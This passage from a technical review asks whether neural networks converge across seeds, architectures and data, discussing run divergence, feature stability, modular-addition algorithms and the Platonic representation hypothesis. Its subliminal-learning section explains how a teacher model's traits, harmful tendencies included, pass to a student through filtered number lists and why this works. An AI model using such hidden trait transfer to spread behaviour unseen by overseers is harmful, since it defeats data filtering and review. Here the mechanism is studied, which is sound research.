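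That procedure takes larger steps and includes weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Das and colleagues argue that these influences accumulate until the initial scale no longer matters, whereas fitting the training data alone doesn't remove its effect. Their experiments concern scale and average accuracy, so they don't establish that networks with different seeds give the same answers. The findings are consistent with those of Kwok and colleagues, because networks that start differently can reach different solutions with the same accuracy.

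### How language models grow apart while improving

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so researchers can compare runs in more detail than by counting errors. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares five PolyPythias runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Copies of each run, saved from step 0 to step 128,000, predicted 4,662 tokens of text they had not trained on. For every pair of runs of the same size, the researchers used KL divergence to measure how much the two sets of probabilities differed, and averaged it over the tokens. The runs went through four phases.

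| Steps | Similarity between runs | What the models were doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changed | Giving every token about the same probability |
| 16 to 256 | Rose sharply | Learning how common each token is, regardless of context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Fell sharply | Starting to use context |
| After 2,000 | Rose slowly in larger models | Getting better at using patterns from earlier in the text |

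The third phase is surprising because the runs became less alike while each got better at predicting the text. To see how this can happen, suppose that only three tokens are possible in a certain context, with true probabilities of 10% for "the", 45% for "dog" and 45% for "cat". The table gives two runs' predictions for these tokens, in that order, at three points in training.

| Point in training | Run A | Run B | Divergence of each run from the truth | Divergence between the runs |
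|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring context | 80, 10, 10 | 80, 10, 10 | 1.15 | 0 |
| First use of context | 10, 70, 20 | 10, 20, 70 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Better use of context | 10, 50, 40 | 10, 40, 50 | 0.006 | 0.02 |

At first, both runs make the same errors. Both then learn that "the" is unlikely to be the next word, but one overestimates the probability of "dog" and the other that of "cat". Their predictions can differ widely only while they are still inaccurate, because two runs that predicted the text perfectly would agree.

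This may be why larger models became more alike faster than smaller ones in the fourth phase. The smallest hardly became more alike, and ended about as far apart as they had started. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that models may need to be a certain size for runs to settle on the same predictions.

Agreement between runs varied widely around the average. Runs agreed most on common tokens and on function words such as "the", "of" and "she", and less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they ended further apart than they started, because at the start every run gave all tokens nearly the same probability. The divergence was about 0.06 for the "'t" that ends words like "don't", but 2.87 for "LEY", a fragment in capitals. Function words are also common, but a regression that included both frequency and word class supported a separate link between each and agreement. Runs also agreed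 strongly on tokens that the finished model predicted with near certainty. Among other tokens, predictability made little difference to agreement.

The cause of the fourth phase is less certain. It begins at about the time models form induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads might make the runs' predictions more stable, but the only evidence is the timing, and the size of the training steps also peaks at around step 2,000. They acknowledge that the changing step size may have influenced the early phases. Their sample of English text was also small, but they found a broadly similar pattern on grammar tests, and the last two phases appeared in a set of BERT models.

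Van der Wal and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in the models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two sets of answers agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they agree completely. Agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. They suspect the early peak arose because all the models gave the same wrong default answers. High agreement early in training may therefore mean that the models had not yet learned to use context. The later plateau is more informative because individual models settled on their final answers without moving closer to those of other seeds.

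Training runs can pass through the same stages even if they disagree on particular answers. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tested nine PolyPythias models, each with 160 million weights, on sentences that repeat a name. Three runs differed in the whole seed, three only in the data order, and three only in the initial weights. All nine temporarily did worse than chance, with an average accuracy of 27.7% at the lowest point. Replacing the second occurrence of the name with a different name weakened the preference for the wrong answer in every run.

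### Equal scores but different rules

Early evidence that random seeds can change what a network learns came from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only the new output layer's initial weights and the order of the examples varied. On ordinary test sentences, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two runs gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

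The researchers then used sentences designed to reveal how the networks reached their answers. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that relies only on which words the sentences share will predict that it does. On such swaps, the runs' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, although guessing would give 50%. On some other constructions, the runs agreed because nearly all were wrong. No run got more than 4% right on passives, where one error was to infer from "the senators were helped by the managers" that the senators helped the managers.

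Grammar and shared words usually both gave the right answer on ordinary examples, so the networks had not been forced to choose between them. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many equally good solutions were available in training and that the seed determined which one a network reached. As remedies, they propose stronger built-in biases or training data that cover more constructions. They point out that children converge on similar grammars despite hearing different sentences.

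Later work connected these differences to loss barriers. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), dividing the 100 networks by whether they generalised well gives essentially the same two groups as dividing them by basin. In this case, at least, networks on opposite sides of a loss barrier judged sentences in different ways.

This can also happen with the concept in the lamp example, whether two things are the same. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, fine-tuned image networks to tell pairs of identical objects from pairs of different ones. They trained their best type of network on squiggles and tested it on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs. Most of the five seeds scored nearly 100% on the new objects, but one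 did much worse. For another type of network, two of the five seeds did much worse. The seeds didn't split into two groups like this for any other combination of network and training pictures. With only five seeds, one failure is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from below 1% to about 70%.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used enough seeds to see such splits clearly. In one experiment, they trained small language models to turn statements into questions. The training questions fitted two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb or moving the main one. Both rules turn "the dog will run" into "will the dog run?", but they give different results for "the dog that can bark will run". Moving the main auxiliary gives the correct "will the dog that can bark run?", while moving the first gives "can the dog that bark will run?". A model scores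 100% on such tests if it always follows the correct rule and 0% if it always follows the other.

The training text also contained other sentences, some with structures that encourage the correct rule and others the wrong one. When 90% of these sentences encouraged the correct rule, most of the 80 six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently. The six-layer models were individually more consistent, but they did not all learn the same rule. Some models learned the wrong rule even when all of these sentences encouraged the correct one. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the sentences were not varied enough.

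### Abilities that appear in some runs

Chance can also decide whether a network acquires an ability. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. As size increased, the proportion of successes grew gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. If 40% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next, a researcher who trains one network of each size may well see what looks like a sudden breakthrough, or may miss the improvement.

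Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they measured the loss on the test answers, which changes smoothly. They did this to address the objection that such jumps result from all-or-nothing scoring, in which a single wrong digit makes a whole answer wrong.

The researchers found the same pattern in larger language models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. Repeated training from scratch would have been too expensive, so they gave the last part of each model new random weights 80 times and continued training on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs of the smaller model scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, the runs split into two groups. Above 20%, every run scored at least about 25%, the score expected from guessing. The larger model consistently reached that level at 10%. Much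 of this result concerns the answer format. It may also understate how much fully independent runs would differ, because the models kept most of their previous training.

The distribution of overall training loss across the 80 seeds had a single peak, even though some models could answer the questions and others could not. A network can lack a particular ability without doing noticeably worse on its training text as a whole.

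Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed such abilities through the training of all fifty PolyPythias models. One test was to continue a repeated sequence. Some runs at the smaller sizes never learned this. All ten runs at 160 million weights and all ten at 410 million did, though at different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The ability appeared abruptly when a model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. Copying those attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the ability appeared gave it most of the ability. Each main test used a single prompt, but the researchers confirmed the findings with several.

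In these cases, seeds differ mainly in how long a model takes to learn something, and training may end before a small model learns it. Larger models or longer training should make the runs agree. The question-forming models are different because each had settled on one of two rules that both fitted the training questions, so they needed data that distinguished the rules.

### What makes chance matter

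The training procedure affects how much the seed matters. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained 40 networks on each of several tasks and summarised how their weights changed. On a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, the runs took different paths, and some succeeded thousands of passes earlier than others. On image classification, all the runs followed one path, but they varied when Hu and colleagues removed two standard stabilising features from the network. Small changes to the arithmetic training made those runs less sensitive to the seed. Hu and colleagues concluded that the sensitivity came from the networks and training methods rather than from the tasks.

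The effect of the data is clearest when one model is tested on many tasks. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena, each with 96 training configurations. The median gap between the best and worst seed was only 0.020 on a rescaled measure of accuracy. The gaps tended to be larger for phenomena that the models had learned less well. For two phenomena with an average accuracy of about 75%, the gaps were 0.177 and 0.141.

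Chance matters most where differences between networks have little effect on training loss. A rare word contributes little to the total loss, and a sentence type that never occurs in the training data contributes nothing. A small model cannot learn everything that would reduce its loss, so separate runs may learn different parts of it. Near the size at which an ability first becomes learnable, some runs acquire it and others don't. Behaviour is much more repeatable on common cases that a network has ample data and capacity to learn, whether or not separate runs learn the same internal features.

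The largest models are too expensive to train dozens of times, so the evidence comes from much smaller ones. If the trends continue, two runs of a very large model would agree closely on ordinary text. They could still differ on tasks they can only just do, and on cases where several rules fit the training data equally well. Researchers would need to test for these differences directly, because the 100 BERT networks scored almost the same on ordinary examples.

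## Whether repeated runs build the same features and algorithms inside

Networks that differ only in their seeds agree closely on common cases, but they could still work differently inside, since the lamp learners gave identical answers by very different methods. To check, researchers have compared single neurons, groups of neurons and whole algorithms across trained networks.

### Matching neurons across seeds

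In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers of the same design on ImageNet from different initial weights. All four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy. The researchers matched units in the same layer of different networks by correlation. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. The share of units without a good match rose steeply after that layer.

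| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units with no match above 0.5 | 17% | 37% | 63% | 92% | 75% |

A unit with no partner may still belong to a group that both networks have. Learner C, which stored the two lamps rotated by 45 degrees, had the same information as learner A but no unit for either lamp. Or one network might use six units to cover the variation among faces where another uses five, leaving one without a partner. Li and colleagues therefore tried to predict each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. This worked fairly well in the first two layers, using an average of 4.7 units in the first and 2.5 in the second. In the later layers the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers could not tell whether the features there were unique to each network or the fitting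 had failed.

Far fewer neurons recur in language models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, trained from different random seeds. Using 100 million tokens of text, they matched each neuron in one model with the most correlated neuron in each of the other four. They then subtracted a baseline, the best correlation after randomly rotating the other model's layer, which keeps the layer's information but scrambles its individual neurons. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized model (about 1.3%) beat the baseline by more than 0.5, compared with 4.2% in the small model.

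This is a stricter test than the one for image networks. A neuron with a correlation of 0.7 and a baseline of 0.3 would pass the earlier test and fail this one. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no threshold is principled. The neurons that passed are silent most of the time and occasionally very active, and most have a clear meaning. For example, one responds when the previous token contains a comma, and another responds to medical text. A neuron with a close match in one of the other models usually had one in all of them, so which neurons recur is not just luck. The remaining neurons have roughly bell-shaped activity, as expected if each mixes many unrelated signals.

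### Splitting activity into features

If a neuron mixes several signals, then matching neurons is the wrong comparison. Researchers now often use a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that they train on the recorded activity of the network they want to study. It turns the activity h into a much longer list of strengths z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activity from that list:

z = σ(W·h + b)

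rebuilt h = D·z + c

Here σ is a function that sets most entries to zero, for instance by keeping only the 64 largest. Each column of D is a direction in the network's activity, and the matching entry of z measures how strongly that direction is present. Training makes the rebuilt activity as close as possible to the original. Researchers treat each column as a candidate feature and infer its meaning from the texts that activate it.

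Many researchers hoped that the features an autoencoder finds would be the ones the network itself uses. In that case, two autoencoders trained on the same network should find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They matched features one to one, once by the rows of W and once by the columns of D, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. For Pythia-160M, a small language model, two autoencoders with about 33,000 features shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them still appeared in none of the other eight, and some of these had clear meanings.

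Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated an average reappearance rate of about 75% per feature. About 52% of the features appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% appeared in at most 5%. The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones and tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing unstable features did much less damage than removing stable ones, both to the autoencoders' reconstruction of the layer's activity and to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many.

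### Why the figures differ

A mean recurrence of 75% can be compared with the 30% and 42%, since it means that on average 75% of one autoencoder's features have a match in another. But Gerasimov and colleagues used a looser matching rule, comparing only the columns of D. They also let several features share one partner, though this made little difference, since one-to-one pairing gave almost the same matches. Their autoencoders were smaller, with about 16,000 features, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as the number of features grows. The language models and layers also differed. With so many differences between the studies, we can't say how much each contributed.

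The share of unstable features also depends on the type of autoencoder. An older type, which penalises the total strength of the features instead of keeping a fixed number of them, had almost no unstable features in GPT-2 (0.3% to 0.6%), but it reconstructed GPT-2's activity less accurately.

Too little training data can also make features look unstable. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B, trained on different amounts of data, with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. The share of strictly matched features was 2% after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although the reconstructed activity was already close to the reference after 5 million. More data did not remove all the instability in the main setting of Gerasimov and colleagues, where the share of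 unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Some of this instability may arise because the activity has no unique set of features. Suppose that part of a network's activity is spread evenly over a plane. One autoencoder covers the plane with three directions, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Another uses 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can rebuild any point by adding positive amounts of at most two of its directions. For example, a point one unit out at 0 degrees is one unit of the first autoencoder's 0-degree feature, or one unit each of the second's features at 60 and 300 degrees. Although both sets cover the same plane, their nearest features are 60 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.5, so none count as a match.

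Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2, where the directions that best summarise one autoencoder's unstable features summarise those of the others nearly as well. They also built artificial data with 80 features pointing in all directions and 20 confined to one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The contrast is weaker in GPT-2, where the unstable features have an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature has this cause.

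None of these figures measures how much two networks differ. The network was frozen throughout, and only the tool for examining it changed. A mismatch of 70% between autoencoders for Llama therefore doesn't mean that a retrained Llama would have 70% new features. Nor is the instability all noise from the tool, because when Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share collapsed. (Automatic descriptions of those features could still get high scores, so a plausible meaning is not enough to show that a feature is real.)

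To measure how much networks vary, researchers would need to train several autoencoders on each of several networks and compare agreement within networks with agreement between them, as Xie and colleagues did with proteins. They could not compare the directions of features across networks, because two networks have different coordinates. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) instead paired features that were active on the same tokens in different language models. The paired features were arranged more similarly than randomly paired ones. But Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or had no top words in common, which raised the scores, so the result describes the best-matched part of each model.

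### Adding on a clock face

Researchers can work out a network's entire algorithm for a few simple tasks. The most studied of these is modular addition, which Hu and colleagues also used. It is arithmetic that wraps around, as on a twelve-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1.

Trained networks often place the numbers on a circle. With twelve hours, each step is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Adding the angles gives 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The network stores coordinates rather than angles, (0.5, −0.87) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3, and has to combine them by the rules of trigonometry:

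cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30 degrees. Nanda and colleagues had found this "clock" algorithm in an earlier network. The algorithm requires multiplication, which a transformer can do with attention, the component that weighs one input by another.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described an algorithm that needs no multiplication. The network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), which lies at 15 degrees, half the angle of the answer. All pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line, like finding a slice of pizza.

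| Sum | Clock result | Pizza midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 12 + 1 = 1 | 30° | 15°, 0.97 from the centre |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 30° | 15°, 0.26 from the centre |
| 5 + 8 = 1 | 30° | 195°, 0.71 from the centre |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 240° | At the centre |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | 300° | At the centre |

To get from the line to the answer, the network has to double the angle, and it can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. For the midpoint (x, y) of 10 and 3:

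|x| − |y| = 0.25 − 0.07 = 0.18

( |x + y| − |x − y| ) / √2 = (0.32 − 0.18) / 1.41 ≈ 0.09

The point (0.18, 0.09) is at about 27 degrees, and the nearest hour is 1.

The last two rows of the table show that the method fails when two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is at the centre and no longer determines a line. Zhong and colleagues' networks added numbers up to 58, wrapping at 59, so no two were exactly opposite, but many were nearly so. The networks got round this by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. One pizza network kept 32.8% of its accuracy with a single circle left and 91.4% with three, while a clock network was still perfectly accurate with three.

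Which algorithm a network learned seemed to depend on its design. Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the attention was learned and how much was fixed and uniform. Networks with mostly fixed attention resembled the pizza algorithm and those with mostly learned attention resembled the clock, with a sharp change between the two. Wider networks needed more learned attention to resemble the clock. Some networks learned neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer networks passed a strict test for arranging the numbers in circles. The others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of those unexplained.

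### The same task, described at different levels

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the question from clocks to other groups. A group is a set of operations that you can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Mathematicians can represent each operation with a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. The rotations of a clock hand can be written this way. Most groups have several basic codes of this kind. For rearrangements, a simple one gives +1 to those made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest.

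Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their networks converted the inputs into such matrices, multiplied them and converted the product back. This held for seven groups, two architectures and four seeds of each, but the networks used different codes. In 50 runs on rearrangements of five objects, most networks learned two codes, usually the even–odd code and a four-dimensional one, while others learned more or different ones. One code never appeared, and the order in which networks learned the others varied. Chughtai and colleagues called this evidence for "weak universality", meaning shared principles, and against "strong universality", meaning the same features and circuits in every network.

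*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the set-up for rearrangements but concluded that the neurons do not multiply matrices. In its account, one kind of neuron adds 1 if the first rearrangement is even and subtracts 1 if it is odd, does the reverse for the second, and is active only if the total is positive. It therefore responds only when the first is even and the second is odd, which means their combination must be odd. Other neurons rule out particular facts about the result, for example that object 5 is in position 1. With five objects and five positions there are 25 such facts, enough to identify any of the 120 rearrangements.

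So two teams studied the same kind of network and described its algorithm differently. We can't tell whether two learners use the same algorithm until we know which algorithm each one uses, and that proved hard to determine even for a network with one hidden layer.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks, pizzas and several other proposals are versions of one method. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which one can identify a number from its remainders. For example, to add 10 and 9 on a twelve-hour clock, one can divide each by 4, which leaves remainders of 2 and 1, and add these to get 3. Dividing each by 3 leaves 1 and 0, which add up to 1. The only hour that leaves 3 when divided by 4 and 1 when divided by 3 is 7, the correct answer.

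A prime number such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use a looser method, in which each circle narrows the answer to a set of numbers that are close together on that circle. Because the circles order the numbers differently, only the right answer is in all the sets. On an ordinary clock face, for example, the right hour scores 1 and its neighbours score cos 30°, or 0.87, which is only slightly less. On a second circle, where each hour is 150 degrees from the next, the neighbours score −0.87, so their total is zero. The right answer totals 2, and the best wrong answers, two hours away, total 1.

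The particular circles hardly matter. McCracken and colleagues prove that m randomly chosen circles are enough, with probability at least ρ, for the right answer to beat every other by more than a fraction δ of its score, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the number of hours. For a 90% chance of a 10% margin, five circles are enough when n is 59, and nine when n is 5,900. That explains how a seed can decide which circles a network learns without affecting its answers. McCracken and colleagues checked the theory on networks with one to four layers. The number of circles grew with the logarithm of n, and in most settings they could replace the neurons with idealised waves and keep perfect accuracy.

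Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, disputing that clocks and pizzas differ much at all. They took a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues and examined all the neurons belonging to one circle together. In both networks, the activity formed the same flat disc of midpoints, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. Across hundreds of networks, the two designs were almost indistinguishable by this test. They conclude that the pure clock is possible in theory but does not arise in ordinary training. In a design that kept the two inputs apart, the activity instead formed a torus, the surface of a ring, in four dimensions, though flattening a torus in the right way gives the disc.

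| Level of description | What separate runs have in common |
|---|---|
| Answers | The same in all networks that solve the task |
| General method | The same, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| How a circle combines two numbers | Clock or pizza, according to Zhong and colleagues; nearly always a disc in those designs, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| Which circles or matrix codes | Varies with the seed |

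Whether the networks converge depends on which row is used to compare them, the same problem that arose with "insulation" and "blubber". The general method is still informative, because a network could have memorised the sums instead, and McCracken and colleagues' theory correctly predicts how the number of circles grows. But their claim to have rescued universality holds only for the upper rows. Someone who wanted to alter one network's arithmetic would need to know which circles it uses, and could not learn that by studying a network trained from another seed.

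### Same picture, different organisation

The circles came from networks trained by the same method, whereas *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that had reached the same output by different kinds of search. Each network draws one picture by taking the coordinates of a point and giving the point's colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked, the site bred variants of the underlying networks, and other visitors continued from those variants. Nobody set out to make the skull or the butterfly that emerged. Kumar and colleagues trained networks of the same design to reproduce those pictures using gradient descent, the usual training method.

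The copies were nearly perfect, but their internal organisation differed from that of the originals. In the Picbreeder skull, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye, and the picture remained a symmetrical skull under many changes. Similar changes to the trained copy warped the picture in ways that didn't correspond to any part of a skull. Kumar and colleagues call the trained copy's organisation "fractured", because it handles the two sides of the face separately, and "entangled", because it mixes unrelated parts together. They call the Picbreeder organisation "unified" and "factored".

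These networks agree on every point of the picture, so gaps in the test data cannot explain the difference between them. The difference appears only when something changes, as it did with Xie and colleagues' proteins.

The comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the difference. Picbreeder networks started small and grew, people selected them at each step, and the successful pictures are a tiny fraction of those bred. Training on one finished picture also doesn't push a network to represent symmetry as a rule, whereas training on thousands of faces might. The experiment shows that networks with identical output can be organised very differently inside, but not that large language models are fractured in this way.

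### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Traits passed from one network to another give further evidence about internal codes. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a student, which was the same model without the instruction, on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. Harmful tendencies passed through filtered numbers in the same way.

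The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student were different models, which suggests that the numbers did not carry a hidden meaning that any model could pick up. An exception was OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same weights.

A simplified network shows how a shared start can have this effect. Suppose that u and v are weights in the network, its output for numbers is 2u + v, and its preference for owls is v.

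1. The teacher's v rises by 0.3, so its liking for owls rises by 0.3 and its output for numbers rises by 0.3 as well.
2. A student with the original weights learns to match the new numbers. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, so u rises twice as much as v.
3. The student matches the teacher when u has risen by 0.12 and v by 0.06, since 2 × 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.3.
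4. The student's liking for owls has risen by 0.06, although it saw only numbers.

If another student's liking for owls depended on a third weight that had no effect on numbers, that student could match the same numbers while its liking for owls stayed the same.

Cloud and colleagues prove a general version. Let Δ be the small change that turned the starting network into the teacher, and J the table of how much each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step at rate η, with squared error, changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between that change and the teacher's is

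Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²

which is never negative. The student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the inputs are about. The argument requires a common start and a small step, and it does not guarantee that any particular trait will pass.

The effect also appeared in a small network for handwritten digits. The student learned only to match some extra, meaningless outputs of the teacher on pictures of random noise. It never saw a digit or a digit label during training, yet it recognised more than half of real digits. A student whose initial weights differed from the teacher's did not gain this ability.

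Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced the effect in language models to the few tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Leaving these tokens out of training largely removed the effect, and rewording the prompts often did too. The transfer is therefore fragile even between models with the same starting weights.

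These experiments indicate that the links between a network's concepts and its incidental outputs depend heavily on its initial weights, but they are not evidence that the concepts themselves differ. Two networks could group animals identically, yet one could fail to pass on a preference for owls to the other, because the weights that store the preference in one have a different role in the other. Reordering a student network's neurons would disrupt the match between its weights and the teacher's, even though all its answers would stay the same. A translation between two networks therefore has to be learned from their responses to the same inputs rather than from the positions of their weights.

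## Whether networks with different designs and data converge

The natural abstraction hypothesis is about learners that differ much more than retrained copies of one design. The best-known claim of this kind about neural networks is in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which argues that networks with different designs, training objectives and data are converging on one statistical model of the world. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. Pictures and sentences are like shadows of the same events, and the paper predicts that capable networks will infer the events from either.

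### A network that sees and a network that reads

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image networks that varied in design, objective and training data. They grouped the networks by performance on a range of new visual tasks and used mutual nearest neighbours to measure how similar the networks in each group were. Networks in more capable groups were more similar to each other.

The researchers then compared image networks with language models that had learned only from text, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The image network processed the pictures and the language model processed the captions. For a picture of a lighthouse, for example, they compared the ten pictures nearest to it in the image network with the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model.

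Better language models shared more neighbours with the image networks, in a nearly linear relationship. More detailed captions also raised the score. The highest score was about 0.16, meaning that about 1.6 of the ten neighbours matched on average. Unrelated representations would score about 0.01, so the agreement is real. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a sign of major differences.

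They give three reasons to expect convergence:

- **More tasks.** Every task rules out some representations, so fewer will do for many tasks than for one. A network that only has to tell dogs from cars can rely on fur, wheels or size. If it also has to tell dogs from wolves and cars from vans, none of these is enough.
- **More capacity.** If a best representation exists, small networks may be unable to reach it and may settle on different approximations. Larger networks of various designs can all get close to it.
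- **A bias towards simplicity.** A large network could fit the same data in many complicated ways, but training tends to find simple solutions. Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with size.

The argument from capacity depends on there being a single best representation. For the networks that learned modular addition, many sets of circles would have worked equally well, and making the networks larger would not favour one set over another. The argument from tasks applies only to general-purpose networks. Huh and colleagues accept that a network that predicts protein structures may share little with one that keeps a car in its lane.

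They also prove that learners converge in an idealised world. The learner trains its representation f so that multiplying the representations of two things, a and b, shows how much more often they occur together than they would by chance:

f(a) · f(b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ) + constant

Suppose rain appears in 10% of scenes, umbrellas in 10%, and both in 8%. By chance, both would appear in only 1%, so the ratio is 8 and its logarithm is about 2.1. If every kind of thing has exactly one picture and one word, the words occur together as often as the pictures do, so a learner that reads will arrive at the same number as a learner that sees. The proof depends on this one-to-one match. If the text uses "bat" for both the animal and the club used in cricket, the learner that reads counts them together while the learner that sees counts them separately, so their representations may differ.

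### Correcting for size and adding candidates

Larger networks get higher scores by chance on some measures, so the rise in similarity might have come from size alone. Gröger and colleagues applied their shuffling correction to the same 1,024 pictures and captions, using 204 pairs formed from 12 language models and 17 image networks. The networks' widths ranged from about a fifth of the number of inputs to eight times as many. Across that range, CKA's chance level for pure noise would rise from about 0.16 to 0.89.

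The correction lowered CKA's correlation with the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For another global measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for mutual nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a narrower hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that networks converge only on which items are close to which. They found the same pattern when comparing language models with video networks, although only the larger video networks showed a clear rise.

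However, ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, which is not very local. With so few candidates, two networks may choose the same neighbour because nothing else is closer. If the collection has only two cars, for example, both networks are likely to match them with each other. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the original items as queries but searched for neighbours among up to 15 million candidates. For one image network and one language model, the overlap fell from 13.5% to 0.8% among the ten nearest neighbours, and from 5.8% to 0.1% for the single nearest neighbour.

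Two image networks, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 when candidates were added. The overlap between the image network and the language model also stayed about the same among the nearest 1% of candidates (150,000 of 15 million). Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network share broad categories but organise the details differently. For a photograph of a car, the image network might find another car at the same angle, while the language model might find a caption that names the same model of car.

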